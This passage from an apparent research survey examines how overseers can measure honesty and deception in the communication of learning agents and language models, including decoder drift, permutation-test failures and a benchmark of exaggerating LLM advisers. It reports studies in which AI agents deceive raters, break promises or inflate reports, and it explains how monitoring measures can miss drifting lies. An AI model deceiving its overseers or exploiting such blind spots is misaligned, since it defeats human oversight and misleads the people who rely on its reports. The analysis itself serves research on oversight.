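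The sender never stops inflating its messages, but both players earn more on average than rational players would in the best equilibrium of the corresponding game. Calvano and colleagues suspect that communication would be less informative if the listener adapted more slowly than the sender. A high listener benefit may therefore mean the listener is good at discounting exaggeration, and a less experienced listener could do much worse with the same sender.

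The direction of a listener's errors can help distinguish a liar from an honest sender with a faulty sensor, even when the listener's average benefit is the same. Suppose the liar in the circular game with a bias of 60° is replaced by an honest sender whose sensor places the listener's target 60° too far to one side or the other, at random. A listener that trusts the reports still misses by 60° and still gains 30° over silence. But its errors now fall equally on both sides of its target, whereas the liar's messages always led it to the sender's target. An investigator who knew both targets could see this difference. Consistent errors towards the sender's target would not prove dishonesty, though, because an honest sender's sensor might also err in that direction.

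## Tracking a signal while the agents keep learning

In Calvano and colleagues' work, the listener always knew the sender's current signaling behavior. An overseer has to estimate that behavior from logs, and during training both the behavior and the listener's interpretation of it keep changing. This makes it hard to tell whether two agents are connected at all, let alone whether one is misleading the other.

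### Influence between agents that never met

*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) tests a standard statistical check on agents that are still learning. The main setting is a public goods game, in which agents repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. After each round, every agent learns how many cooperated but not which ones. There is no message channel, so the agents' actions are the only signals.

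The learners use Q-learning. Each keeps a running estimate of the reward for every action in every situation. It either picks the action with the highest estimate or explores by choosing at random. The chance of exploring starts at 100% and falls to 2% by round 7,823 of 12,000.

Papadopoulos and Psannis measured influence with transfer entropy, I(Xₜ₊₁; Yₜ | Xₜ). This is the information that agent Y's current action gives about agent X's next action, beyond what X's own current action already gives. Estimates from finite data are rarely exactly zero even when two agents have nothing to do with each other, so researchers need to know how large a value chance alone could produce. A permutation test supplies this:

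1. Compute the transfer entropy from the recorded actions.
2. Shuffle Y's actions into a random order, leave X's alone, and compute it again.
3. Do this 200 times.
4. Report an influence if no more than 9 of the 200 shuffled versions reach the original value.

With unconnected agents, this should give a false alarm about 5% of the time. But the test is valid only if, without any influence, Y's actions are equally likely to come in any order. An agent that cooperates often early in training and rarely later does not meet this condition.

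To count false alarms, Papadopoulos and Psannis paired agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. The test gave a false alarm for all 2,000 pairs. In a second game, where agents advance along a corridor and their payoffs depend on how many arrive together, it gave a false alarm for 1,999 of 2,000 pairs.

Suppose two unconnected agents each press a button in half of the rounds during the first half of training and never press it in the second half. Over the whole run, each presses in 25% of rounds. But in the rounds when one presses, the other does so 50% of the time, because every press happens in the first half. Shuffling one agent's record spreads its presses over the whole run and brings the 50% down to 25%. The original record therefore shows a stronger association than the shuffled ones, even though the agents are unconnected.

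Giving each agent its own exploration schedule left the false-alarm rate at 100%. Holding exploration constant reduced it to 23.5%, which is still far too high, probably because learning also changes the agents' behaviour. Under constant exploration, the rate was higher for learners with neural networks, at 44%. Papadopoulos and Psannis also reproduced the failure without agents, using random sequences of zeros and ones. The test flagged every pair when the frequency of ones drifted, and 5.8% of pairs when they held the frequency constant at the same overall average.

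Ordinary mutual information failed in the same way, giving false alarms in all 400 pairs. The test should therefore also fail on messages if the sender and the listener both change their habits during the period analysed. A similar test by Buscemi and colleagues avoids this problem because it reassigned messages among separate runs of models that were not training.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to discard the rounds before exploration levels off, which here means two-thirds of the data. Another keeps all the data but divides the run into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and shuffles Y's actions only within each block. The agents' habits change little within a block, so the shuffled versions keep the drift and lose only the round-by-round connection. The third also shuffles within blocks, but computes the transfer entropy conditional on the block. These are the false-alarm rates, which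 should be about 5%:

| Remedy | Public goods, one learner | Public goods, four learners | Corridor game, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the early rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Condition on the block | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks, although no remedy was good enough for four learners in the public goods game. Because a test that never reports anything also has a low false-alarm rate, they checked sensitivity by making one agent copy the other's previous action in 4% of rounds. Shuffling within blocks detected this link in 82.5% of pairs, compared with 58.0% for conditioning and 48.5% for discarding the early rounds. The original test flagged every pair, linked or not, so its detections were uninformative.

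Shuffling within blocks depends on the drift being slow. When Papadopoulos and Psannis made the frequencies change noticeably within a block, false alarms rose to 31.75%. The method can also miss an influence that builds up slowly, because the shuffled versions retain slow changes.

One way to avoid both problems is to compare many independent runs at the same round, instead of pooling different rounds of one run. This gave 1 false alarm in 30 tests in the public goods game and 2 in 30 in the corridor game. But each test needed 30 to 50 runs, and nobody training a large system is likely to repeat the training that many times.

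### One algorithm, a hundred results

Repeated runs also matter because the same setup can produce very different results. Papadopoulos and Psannis put two Q-learners in a public goods game with three agents that followed fixed rules, and ran it with 100 random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. After exploration had levelled off, they measured the mutual information between the number of cooperators an agent had seen and the action it took next. The two learners averaged 0.623 and 0.622 bits, but individual results ranged from 0 to 0.918. The value was above 0.6 bits in 66 runs and below 0.3 in 16.

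The code and settings were identical each time. A researcher who trained the agents only once might have concluded either that this algorithm makes agents responsive to others or that it makes them indifferent. These figures describe actions rather than messages, but a learned code depends on early luck in much the same way, as the urn learners in Lewis's game showed.

Mutual information was inconsistent even for an agent that never learned. Under one fixed rule, which was to cooperate if most agents had cooperated in the previous round, it ranged from 0.004 to 1 bit because the other agents determined how much the number of cooperators varied.

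A sender that always reports truthfully which of two states holds conveys 1 bit when the states are equally likely, but only 0.469 bits when one of them holds 90% of the time. A fall in mutual information during training may therefore mean only that the states have become more predictable. To rule this out, an overseer should also log the entropy of the states.

### From truthful to lying

Now suppose the states stay equally likely and the sender gradually changes from always telling the truth to always lying. If r is its reliability, the mutual information is

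I(S; M) = 1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂ (1 − r)

The table illustrates this with the two-state game from the first section, in which the listener earns 1 for naming the right state. The values are not experimental results.

| Reliability | Mutual information (bits) | Causal influence on a trusting listener (bits) | Benefit to a trusting listener | Benefit to a listener that keeps relearning the code |
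|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.469 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.881 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.881 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.469 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Mutual information falls to zero and then recovers completely, because a consistent liar's messages carry as much information as a truthful sender's, with the labels swapped. An overseer who watched only this number might think the agents had lost their code and then regained it.

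Causal influence moves in the opposite direction. The figures here follow Lowe and colleagues' printed formula, whose weights give a perfectly reliable sender zero influence because it never varies its message within a state. A sender that chooses its messages at random gets the highest score. If the experimenter weights both messages equally, the influence on a trusting listener is 1 bit at every level of reliability, so the measure doesn't change as the signal drifts.

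Only the trusting listener's benefit falls steadily as the lies increase. The benefit to a listener that keeps relearning the code would fall but soon recover, as the mutual information does.

If the two states are equally likely, mutual information is zero exactly when half the messages are false, however the sender divides its lies between the states. This doesn't hold when one state is more likely than the other. If danger is present in 10% of rounds and the sender always reports "all clear", only 10% of its messages are false, but they give no information about whether danger is present.

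Pooling created a false connection in Papadopoulos and Psannis's data, but it can also hide a real one. Suppose the sender is 90% reliable in the first half of the log and 10% reliable in the second. Each half conveys 0.531 bits per message, but in the combined log the messages are right half the time and the mutual information is zero.

### Frozen and refitted decoders

An overseer can detect the change by keeping an old decoder. For each message m, a decoder assigns a probability q(s | m) to each state s. A refitted decoder relearns these probabilities from recent data at every checkpoint, so it always uses the sender's current code. A frozen decoder keeps the probabilities it learned earlier.

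One way to score a decoder is by how much probability it gives to the true state, compared with the state's prior probability p(s):

J = Σ p(s, m) log₂ [ q(s | m) / p(s) ]

The sum uses the current frequencies of states and messages. If the decoder is up to date, q(s | m) equals the true posterior p(s | m), and J is just the mutual information. For an older decoder, multiply and divide by p(s | m) inside the logarithm, which splits the sum in two:

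J = I(S; M) − Σ p(m) D_KL[ p(s | m) ‖ q(s | m) ]

The frozen decoder's score is therefore the mutual information minus the average divergence between the new posteriors and the old ones. Unlike mutual information, the score can be negative, which means the decoder would predict better by ignoring the messages.

Suppose a sender's reliability falls from 90% to 30%. The refitted decoder scores +0.12 bits. The frozen decoder still assigns a probability of 0.9 to the state the message names, but that state is the true one in only 30% of rounds, so its score is 0.3 log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.7 log₂ (0.1/0.5) = −1.37 bits. The penalty for using the old code is 1.49 bits.

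The next table shows the same decline in steps of 10 percentage points and adds a decoder that is always one checkpoint out of date.

| Reliability | Refitted now | Fitted one checkpoint ago | Frozen at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | – | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.42 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.74 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.00 | −1.05 |
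| 30% | 0.12 | 0.09 | −1.37 |

A decoder that is only slightly out of date never does much worse than chance, even though the sender has gone from mostly telling the truth to mostly lying. Frequent refitting therefore hides slow drift that the decoder frozen at the start shows clearly.

A listener can benefit from trusting the sender even when the score is negative. At 70% reliability, the frozen decoder scores −0.10 bits, but a listener that acts on the messages still earns 0.2 more per round than it would without them. The score is negative because the decoder is 90% confident when it should be 70% confident.

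A negative score doesn't prove dishonesty either. If sender and listener swap the meanings of their two symbols together, the score of a decoder frozen at 90% reliability will drop to about −2 bits, while the listener understands the messages as well as before. Honesty depends on the convention the listener uses, so an overseer should also score the messages with the listener's current interpretation. If that score is far below the refitted decoder's, the messages contain information that the listener is misreading. Either a deliberate lie or a sensor wired backwards could cause this.

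Blumenkamp and Prorok's decoder was frozen, and it worked because the listeners were frozen too. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) trains an outside decoder to work out agents' goals from their messages and actions, but keeps the agents' communication code fixed throughout each experiment. An overseer could not count on the code staying fixed during training.

A decoder from one training run may also be useless in another. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, each independently trained receiver learned its own mapping from symbols to states. When the experimenters paired senders and receivers from different runs, the compatibility of their codes at the first step correlated at 0.71 with how much communication helped over the whole episode.

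Researchers have begun to use frozen detectors on language models as well. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) applies eight of them to a model's internal states as it works through a task, to predict whether it will deceive. Their average score rose from 51.2% after one step to 80.0% after ten, where 50% is chance. Because the detectors did not change, refitting can't explain the rise. However, the study follows a model through a single task rather than through training.

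### Codes that never settle

The sender's drift has so far had a starting point and an end, but sometimes the players keep adjusting to each other indefinitely. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith simulated large populations of senders and listeners under the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than its population's average and declines if it earns less. For each of ten levels of common interest, they generated 1,500 random three-state games and ran each game from 1,000 random starting populations. They then measured how much information the listeners' acts carried about the state.

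The proportion of runs in which communication evolved rose steadily with common interest. It closely matched the proportion of games with an informative equilibrium in their earlier study (correlation 0.999). When sender and listener ranked the acts in exactly opposite order in every state, a small share of runs still had communication, but none of these runs was heading for an equilibrium.

In one such game, senders always use message 1 in state 3, sometimes use it in state 2, and never use it in state 1. When they use it less in state 2, it becomes better evidence for state 3. More listeners then respond with act 2, which is the best act for listeners in state 3 and the worst for senders. But act 2 in state 2 earns the senders 99 and the listeners only 1, so senders start using message 1 in state 2 again. Listeners then move back to act 1, and the cycle repeats.

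The mutual information stays between 0.67 and 0.69 bits throughout this cycle, so a log of it would look nearly constant, even though each side keeps trying to exploit the other and the meaning of message 1 keeps shifting.

Another game appeared chaotic. At times the information alternated between 1.58 bits, enough to identify the state every time, and 0.91 bits. Senders were perfectly informative about half the time, and listeners used this in ways that benefited themselves and harmed the senders. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith offer no simple explanation for the whole run, most of which depended on haphazard details of the two populations.

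Opposite rankings are not quite total conflict, since some outcomes can still be fairly good for both sides. The philosopher Elliott Wagner's *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012) had already shown that partial information can persist under dynamics that never converge, even in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. At an equilibrium of such a game, the channel can't benefit either player, because the sender could always babble and the listener could always ignore the message, so each can guarantee itself at least what it would get in silence. Information can persist only because both sides keep adapting.

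These results may not carry over to trained agents. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added a small rate of random mutation between strategies, communication disappeared from every run with fully opposed rankings. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues explain in *Some dynamics of signaling games* (2014) that the replicator dynamics of signalling games are generally not structurally stable, so a small change in the rules can produce a qualitatively different outcome. Agents that keep exploring are arguably closer to the version with mutation.

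The replicator dynamics also require the researcher to list every strategy in advance. *Maynard Smith revisited* instead applies multi-agent reinforcement learning to the Philip Sidney game, in which an animal can signal that it needs help. The learners arrived at a convention that earlier studies had often left out, in which the donor gives only if there is no signal. An overseer who assumed that a signal meant "I am needy" would have interpreted it as the opposite of what it meant.

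### Buyers that hide what they want

Agents can also deliberately reduce the information in their signals. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models a buyer who first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller sees the choice and the distances, then sets prices for a second purchase. The buyer's values for the two items add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

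A naive buyer weighs value against distance. If it walks 8 steps for an apple with the orange only 2 steps away, the apple is probably worth at least 8 to it, and the seller can charge just under 8. A more sophisticated buyer anticipates this. When the apple is very close, the buyer takes it even if it prefers the orange, so that the seller will think it likes apples and offer the orange at a low price. Because the buyer makes the same choice whatever its preferences, the seller learns almost nothing about them from that choice.

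A seller that anticipates this trick ignores the buyer's choice in such cases. A buyer that anticipates the sceptical seller can gain little by further deception. Alon and colleagues gave the agents no reward for hiding information. The agents only maximised their earnings, and this reduced the mutual information between the buyer's preferences and its first choice.

Alon and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the buyer's actual behaviour and the behaviour the seller expected, because low mutual information alone would not show whether the seller had been fooled. The divergence was large when a naive seller faced a buyer that anticipated its reasoning, and much smaller when the seller was sceptical. It is similar to the frozen decoder's penalty, but it compares probabilities of actions given preferences, whereas the penalty compares probabilities of states given messages.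 The divergence, averaged over the buyer's preferences, is always at least as large as the penalty.

The agents in this model play only once and do not learn from experience. The results compare buyers and sellers that reason to different depths, so they suggest what training might produce but do not show how behavior would change during training.

### Records from training

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 log information measures at successive checkpoints as agents learn. More often, researchers report a rate of deception before and after training. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) does this for language-model agents on three tasks. The models already deceived in two of the tasks before this training, and reinforcement learning for task success raised the deception rate to nearly 100% in all three. Human raters seldom inspect everything an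 agent has done, so training can reward actions that improve the result but that raters would object to if they saw them. The paper's own training method brought the rate close to zero.

A rate of this kind doesn't determine how much information the reports carry. An agent that always reports success deceives its rater every time it fails, and its reports carry no information about the outcome. An agent that reverses every report also deceives its rater every time it fails, but anyone who knew it did this could work out the outcome from its reports.

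## Language-model advisers that add their bias to the truth

Calvano and colleagues' sender, which keeps inflating its messages, plays a version of a game that economists have studied for over forty years. *Truthful AI Advisors*, the honesty benchmark mentioned in the first section, tests language models on the same game. The game is a useful test because theory predicts exactly how much a self-interested sender can convey. The models conveyed far more than that, mostly in messages that were false if taken literally.

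### The Crawford–Sobel model

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cheap talk about a state that can lie anywhere on a scale. In the benchmark's version, the state ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the listener takes action a, the payoffs are

listener: −(a − ω)²

sender: −(a − ω − b)²

The listener wants the action to match the state, while the sender wants it to be higher by a bias b. A mechanic who earns a little more from each extra repair is in roughly this position when advising a customer how much work a car needs.

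If the listener believed exact reports, the sender would add b to the true number. If the listener expected this and subtracted b, the sender would do better by adding another b, so exact reports can't be sustained in equilibrium. Vague reports can be, because a sender who wants to exaggerate has to claim a different interval, and the listener's response may overshoot what the sender wants. In equilibrium the sender therefore reports, in effect, only which of several intervals contains the true number. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct.

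The lengths of the intervals follow from the sender's position at a boundary. Suppose two neighbouring intervals meet at t, the lower one has length ℓ and the upper one has length ℓ′. The listener responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval, so the two possible actions are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2. A sender whose state is exactly t must be indifferent between them, so its ideal action, t + b, lies halfway between the two:

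t + b = t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4, so ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to 1:

Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

The first interval must have a positive length, which requires N(N − 1) < 1/(2b). The greatest possible number of intervals is therefore the largest whole number strictly below

½ [1 + √(1 + 2/b)]

With b = 0.08, this expression is 3.05, so the sender can use at most three intervals. The first has length (1 − 0.96)/3, or about 0.013, and each later interval is 0.32 longer than the one before it, so the other two have lengths 0.333 and 0.653. The boundaries between them are at 0.013 and 0.347, and the listener's three actions are 0.007, 0.18 and 0.673. A sender whose state is 0.3 wants an action of 0.38. Reporting its interval truthfully gets it 0.18, which is 0.20 too low, while claiming the top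 interval would get it 0.673, which is 0.293 too high, so it tells the truth.

Other equilibria have fewer intervals, including babbling, which has only one. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) argues that the equilibrium with the most intervals is the natural prediction, partly because both players prefer it. At a bias of 0.08, the listener's average loss is 0.0833 with one interval, 0.0272 with two and 0.0263 with three. The sender's loss is always b², or 0.0064, higher than the listener's, so it falls by the same amounts.

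### What the models did

The benchmark's first run collected 12,000 messages from four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model received 200 states at each of five biases, under each of three prompts. All three prompts stated the exact state, the bias and the sender's incentive, and asked for one short message. One prompt was neutral, the second told the model to maximise its own payoff, and the third told it that "accurate and honest communication is important". An extension brought the totals to eight models and 39,569 messages.

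To score informativeness, the benchmark sorts both the states and the actions that a listener would infer from the messages into 20 bins. It divides the mutual information between the binned states and actions by its maximum, log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits, so a perfectly revealing sender scores 1. The three-interval code for b = 0.08 conveys 0.953 bits after binning and scores 0.22.

Across the four positive biases, the best equilibrium would score between 0.18 and 0.53. The eight models together scored between 0.82 and 0.96, and each revealed more than the equilibrium predicts. The first run's results show this in more detail, with the last two columns describing the straight line that best fits the number in the message to the true state.

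| Bias | Most intervals possible | Score in that equilibrium | Score of the four models | Slope of the line | Intercept of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.944 | 0.999 | 0.007 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.894 | 0.994 | 0.035 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.831 | 0.968 | 0.077 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.776 | 0.904 | 0.130 |

The models reported the state when they had no bias and approximately the state plus the bias when they had one, a pattern known in the benchmark as linear exaggeration. The slope falls a little at the higher biases, partly because actions can't exceed 1. A sender that added 0.12 but never went above 1 would produce a slope of about 0.96, so this ceiling explains less than half of the fall to 0.904.

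Messages were almost equally informative under the payoff prompt and the honesty prompt. This comparison can't show whether the honesty prompt made the messages truer, because adding a constant to every message leaves the mutual information unchanged. The intercepts are better evidence. A third of the messages came from the honesty prompt. If those had been true, the average offset at a bias of 0.08 should have been about 0.053, unless the other prompts produced extra exaggeration. The average was 0.077, so asking for honesty apparently did little to stop the models from adding their bias.

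### Lying, exaggerating or failing to play the game

Taken as reports of the state, nearly all of these messages were false, even though the models had been told the state to several decimal places. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value that the agent considers most probable, so by that definition these answers were dishonest. Yet a listener who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the state almost exactly. Sobel's point about fully anticipated lies applies here because such a listener loses nothing.

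But none of the three prompts specified whether the listener knew b, although all of them described the sender's incentive and the neutral and payoff prompts also described the listener's. This omission weakens both the case for calling the exaggeration transparent and the comparison with Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium, in which both players know the bias.

Most messages were bare numbers such as "0.0592", which could be recommendations rather than claims about the state. On this more charitable reading, a sender with a state of 0.30 that writes "0.38" is openly naming the action it wants. I would not rely on this reading too heavily, because a listener trying to learn the state could easily take the number for the state. A prompt that made the model write "the state is" before its number would largely settle which reading is right.

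The models exaggerate by exactly the amount that is best for a sender whose listener believes everything. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add naive listeners to the Crawford–Sobel model, with no upper limit on the state. If a share α of the listeners take every message literally and the sender cares about the average response, the sender reports the state plus b/α, where b is its bias. With a bias of 0.08 and half the listeners naive, it adds 0.16. The naive half choose an action 0.16 above the state and the rest work out the true state, so the average action is 0.08 above the state, as the sender wants. If every listener is naive, the sender reports the state plus b, as the models did.

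In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) applied a similar idea to people. They had 118 students play a version with five states and classified the senders by how many steps ahead they seemed to reason. Level-0 senders tell the truth. Level-1 senders expect the listener to believe them, so they name the action they want. Level-2 senders expect the listener to discount this, so they exaggerate further. About 39% of the senders fitted level 1 best, and 12–14% fitted level 0. On this scale the language models look like level-1 players. Cai and Wang (2006) had already found that human senders also "overcommunicate" in this kind of game, revealing more than the equilibrium allows.

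An aversion to lying could produce almost the same numbers. Kartik and colleagues also consider a sender whose payoff falls by k times the square of its exaggeration, and a listener who correctly infers the state. The exaggeration is zero for the lowest state and rises towards b/k. If k is 1 and b is 0.08, it has already reached 0.072 at a state of 0.11. The benchmark's states can't exceed 1, which changes the prediction near the top. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that, with such a limit, senders with low states reveal them through inflated messages, while senders with different high states can send the same message. It is hard to tell from the benchmark's data whether a model's exaggeration reflects an aversion to big lies or an assumption that the listener will believe it. Telling the model that the listener will subtract b might help separate the two explanations, because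 a level-2 player would respond by adding more.

*Truthful AI Advisors* concludes that the models can play strategically but don't unless asked, so their propensity explains the result better than the third possibility, a lack of competence. In a separate test, the benchmark gave each model the number of intervals in the equilibrium. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The models without this step never exceeded 0.5%.

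This is convincing for the best reasoning models, because the hint doesn't give the boundaries and they had to calculate them. It is less convincing for a model that succeeded a fifth of the time, and the other group showed no sign of the ability. The hint also supplies the least obvious step, the idea of using intervals. A model that can solve the problem once it is told the form of the answer might not have found that form by itself. The models also varied in basic understanding. When asked to state the listener's and the sender's ideal actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 15 times out of 15 and GPT-4o 13 times. Llama was right only once, so its messages may have done little more than repeat the numbers in its prompt.

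It would also be odd to call the models' behaviour a failure if the alternative is the equilibrium. These are the average losses at a bias of 0.08, ignoring the states near 1 where there is no room to exaggerate:

| | Listener's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative messages | 0.0833 | 0.0897 |
| Three intervals, the best equilibrium | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
| State plus bias, taken literally | 0.0064 | 0 |
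| State plus bias, corrected by the listener | 0 | 0.0064 |

Even a listener who always believes the exaggeration does better than a listener in the best equilibrium, where every message is true. Taking the messages literally is worse than having no messages only when the bias exceeds about 0.29. The practical risk therefore depends on the size of the adviser's bias and whether the listener knows about it. People are unreliable at correcting for bias. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* cites research suggesting that listeners may give biased messages too much weight or too little.

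### How a decoder can mistake speech for silence

All these scores depend on a decoder that turns each message into the action a listener would infer. The benchmark's main decoder looks for a number in the message and uses a straight line to map that number to the state. It fits the line on four-fifths of the messages and applies it to the rest, so that it can't score well by memorising. If a message has no number, the decoder uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model produces to represent the meaning of a text. In the first run, 98.4% of the messages contained a number.

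The benchmark also tested other decoders on the same messages. The last column gives the share of the variation in the state that each decoder explained in the rounds without bias, where the models told the truth.

| Decoder | Average score at positive biases | Variation explained at zero bias |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the stated number as it is | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Fits a line to the number, with embeddings as a fallback | 0.86 | 0.99 |
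| Fits a line to embeddings only | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Compares embeddings with those of similar messages | 0.24 | – |

*Truthful AI Advisors* warns that the embedding scores look like near-babbling. Because the average score in the best equilibrium is 0.32, researchers who used only embeddings might have made a worse mistake and concluded that language models play the Crawford–Sobel equilibrium almost perfectly.

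The fault lies in how embeddings represent numerals. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The right answer's embedding should be closer to the question's, but on average it was closer only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MiniLM-L6, the embedding model the benchmark used, scored between 49% and 53% on every number format. The best result for any model and format was 74%, so a newer embedding model would have helped but not solved the problem.

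Small samples can also make a poor decoder look better than it is. Each combination of model, prompt and bias had only 200 messages for 400 possible pairs of state and action bins (20 of each). If a decoder guessed at random, evenly over the bins, the uncorrected formula would give a score of about 0.30. The embedding decoders probably didn't spread their guesses so evenly, but some of their apparent information may have come from chance.

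Binning can also make the measured information too low. Adding 0.08 to every report shifts it by 1.6 bins, so the reports from any one bin of states fall into two neighbouring bins, split 60 to 40. This lowers the measured information by 0.97 of the 4.32 bits, even though the listener could recover every state. It is probably one reason why using the reported number as it is gave 0.70, while fitting a line, which removes the offset before binning, gave 0.86.

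Line fitting then failed on a different kind of message. GPT-5.5 reported exactly the seven intervals of the equilibrium for a bias of 0.01, which should score 0.529. Fitting a single straight line to all its messages gave 0.170, close to the score for silence. A correction raised the score to 0.540.

The line may do this much damage because the first number in a message did not always mean the same thing. If the model consistently gave the interval's position, as in "interval 3", each interval would get its own predicted action. But suppose half the messages give the position, from 1 to 7, and half give the interval's lower boundary, from 0 to 0.74. A line fitted to both would be nearly flat because the numbers go up to 7. It would predict a state between 0.39 and 0.42 for every message that gives a boundary, whichever interval the message named.

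The check at zero bias would not catch this error because it uses messages that state a single number, and a decoder can read those perfectly and still misread intervals. Researchers need a test with known answers for every format the sender uses, and a sender may adopt a new format when the prompt changes.

The first run also used a faulty algorithm to count the intervals in the sender's code. It reported two intervals even at zero bias, where the models revealed the state almost perfectly. *Truthful AI Advisors* attributes this to the difficulty of fitting steps to a straight line, but the main cause seems to be the algorithm's penalty for each extra interval. With 200 evenly spread states and perfect messages, two intervals score 14.8 and three score 17.7. The algorithm picks the lowest score, so it would report two intervals for a sender that concealed nothing.

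### What a low score can mean

Most of these errors made the messages look less informative than they were, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a standard result called the data-processing inequality, which says that processing a signal can't add information about its source. If M is the message and D(M) is what the decoder makes of it, then

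I(S; D(M)) ≤ I(S; M)

Apart from sampling error, a decoder's score is therefore a lower limit on the information in the messages. A high score on messages new to the decoder shows that the information is there, but a low score may mean either that the sender revealed little or that the decoder couldn't read the messages. Before reporting that an agent is withholding information, an overseer would have to rule out the second explanation, which is hard because ordinary language can express the same fact in countless ways.

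One alternative needs no fitted decoder. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) studies systems in which one language model summarises a text for another. It estimates the information in a summary from the probabilities the first model assigns to it. If the model was much more likely to write this summary for the actual text than for other texts, the summary carries a lot of information about the text. For an adviser, one would compare how likely it was to write "0.38" in the actual state and in other states.

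This method doesn't interpret the message, so it can't misread a numeral. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers restrict. It would also count any difference in wording that depends on the state, including differences that no listener would notice.

Neither method would reveal the exaggeration. The adviser's own probabilities show only that its message depends on the state, and a fitted line subtracts the offset before scoring. The benchmark's decoder thus resembles the refitted decoders of the previous section, which adapt to a sender's lies as they appear. Comparing the numbers the models wrote with the true states, using the plain meaning of the numerals as the convention, provided the evidence that the models were adding their bias.

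## Language-model agents that promise to cooperate

Researchers can check an adviser's message against the state the adviser was given, but they can check an agent's announcement of its next move only against the move it then makes. Speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action, seems well suited to such announcements. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube; see the first section) applies a version of this measure to language models playing the prisoner's dilemma.

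The players were copies of Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google. In each of 30 rounds, two players chose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earned them 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner nothing. The program flipped each chosen move with 10% probability, so a player who saw a defection couldn't tell whether the opponent had meant it. A hidden persona in the prompt made each agent neutral (interested only in its own payoff), benevolent (unwilling to deceive) or deceptive (free to mislead if this served its interest). After choosing a move, each agent wrote one sentence, which its opponent read before the next round.

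The neutral persona's messages carried 0.49 bits of information about its next action, the benevolent persona's 0.50 and the deceptive persona's 0.02. The neutral persona broke 1.1% of its promises to cooperate, the benevolent persona broke none, and the deceptive persona broke 84%.

### Why the deceptive persona scored near zero

Tirapongprasert and colleagues take the low score as a sign of lying, but the deceptive persona made much the same promises whatever it did, promising cooperation in 89% of the rounds where it defected and 75% of those where it cooperated.

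These rates are enough to reconstruct the score approximately. If the persona defects in a share d of rounds, the share of its promises that it breaks is

0.89d / [0.89d + 0.75(1 − d)]

The paper gives this share as 84% in one place and 83% in another, which implies that d is about 0.81. The persona then promises cooperation in 0.81 × 0.89 + 0.19 × 0.75 = 86.3% of rounds. Writing h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p, the mutual information is

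I(M; A) = h(0.863) − 0.81 h(0.89) − 0.19 h(0.75) = 0.575 − 0.405 − 0.154 = 0.016 bits

This is close to the published 0.02. An exact match would be a coincidence, because the published figure relates each message to the action in the next round and accounts for the moves the players have just seen.

The next table keeps the same moves and changes only what the agent says.

| Agent | Defects | Promises broken | Mutual information |
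|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive persona, reconstructed | 81% | 83% | 0.016 bits |
| Promises cooperation every time | 81% | 81% | 0 bits |
| Always announces the opposite of its move | 81% | 100% | 0.70 bits |
| Always announces its move | 81% | 0% | 0.70 bits |

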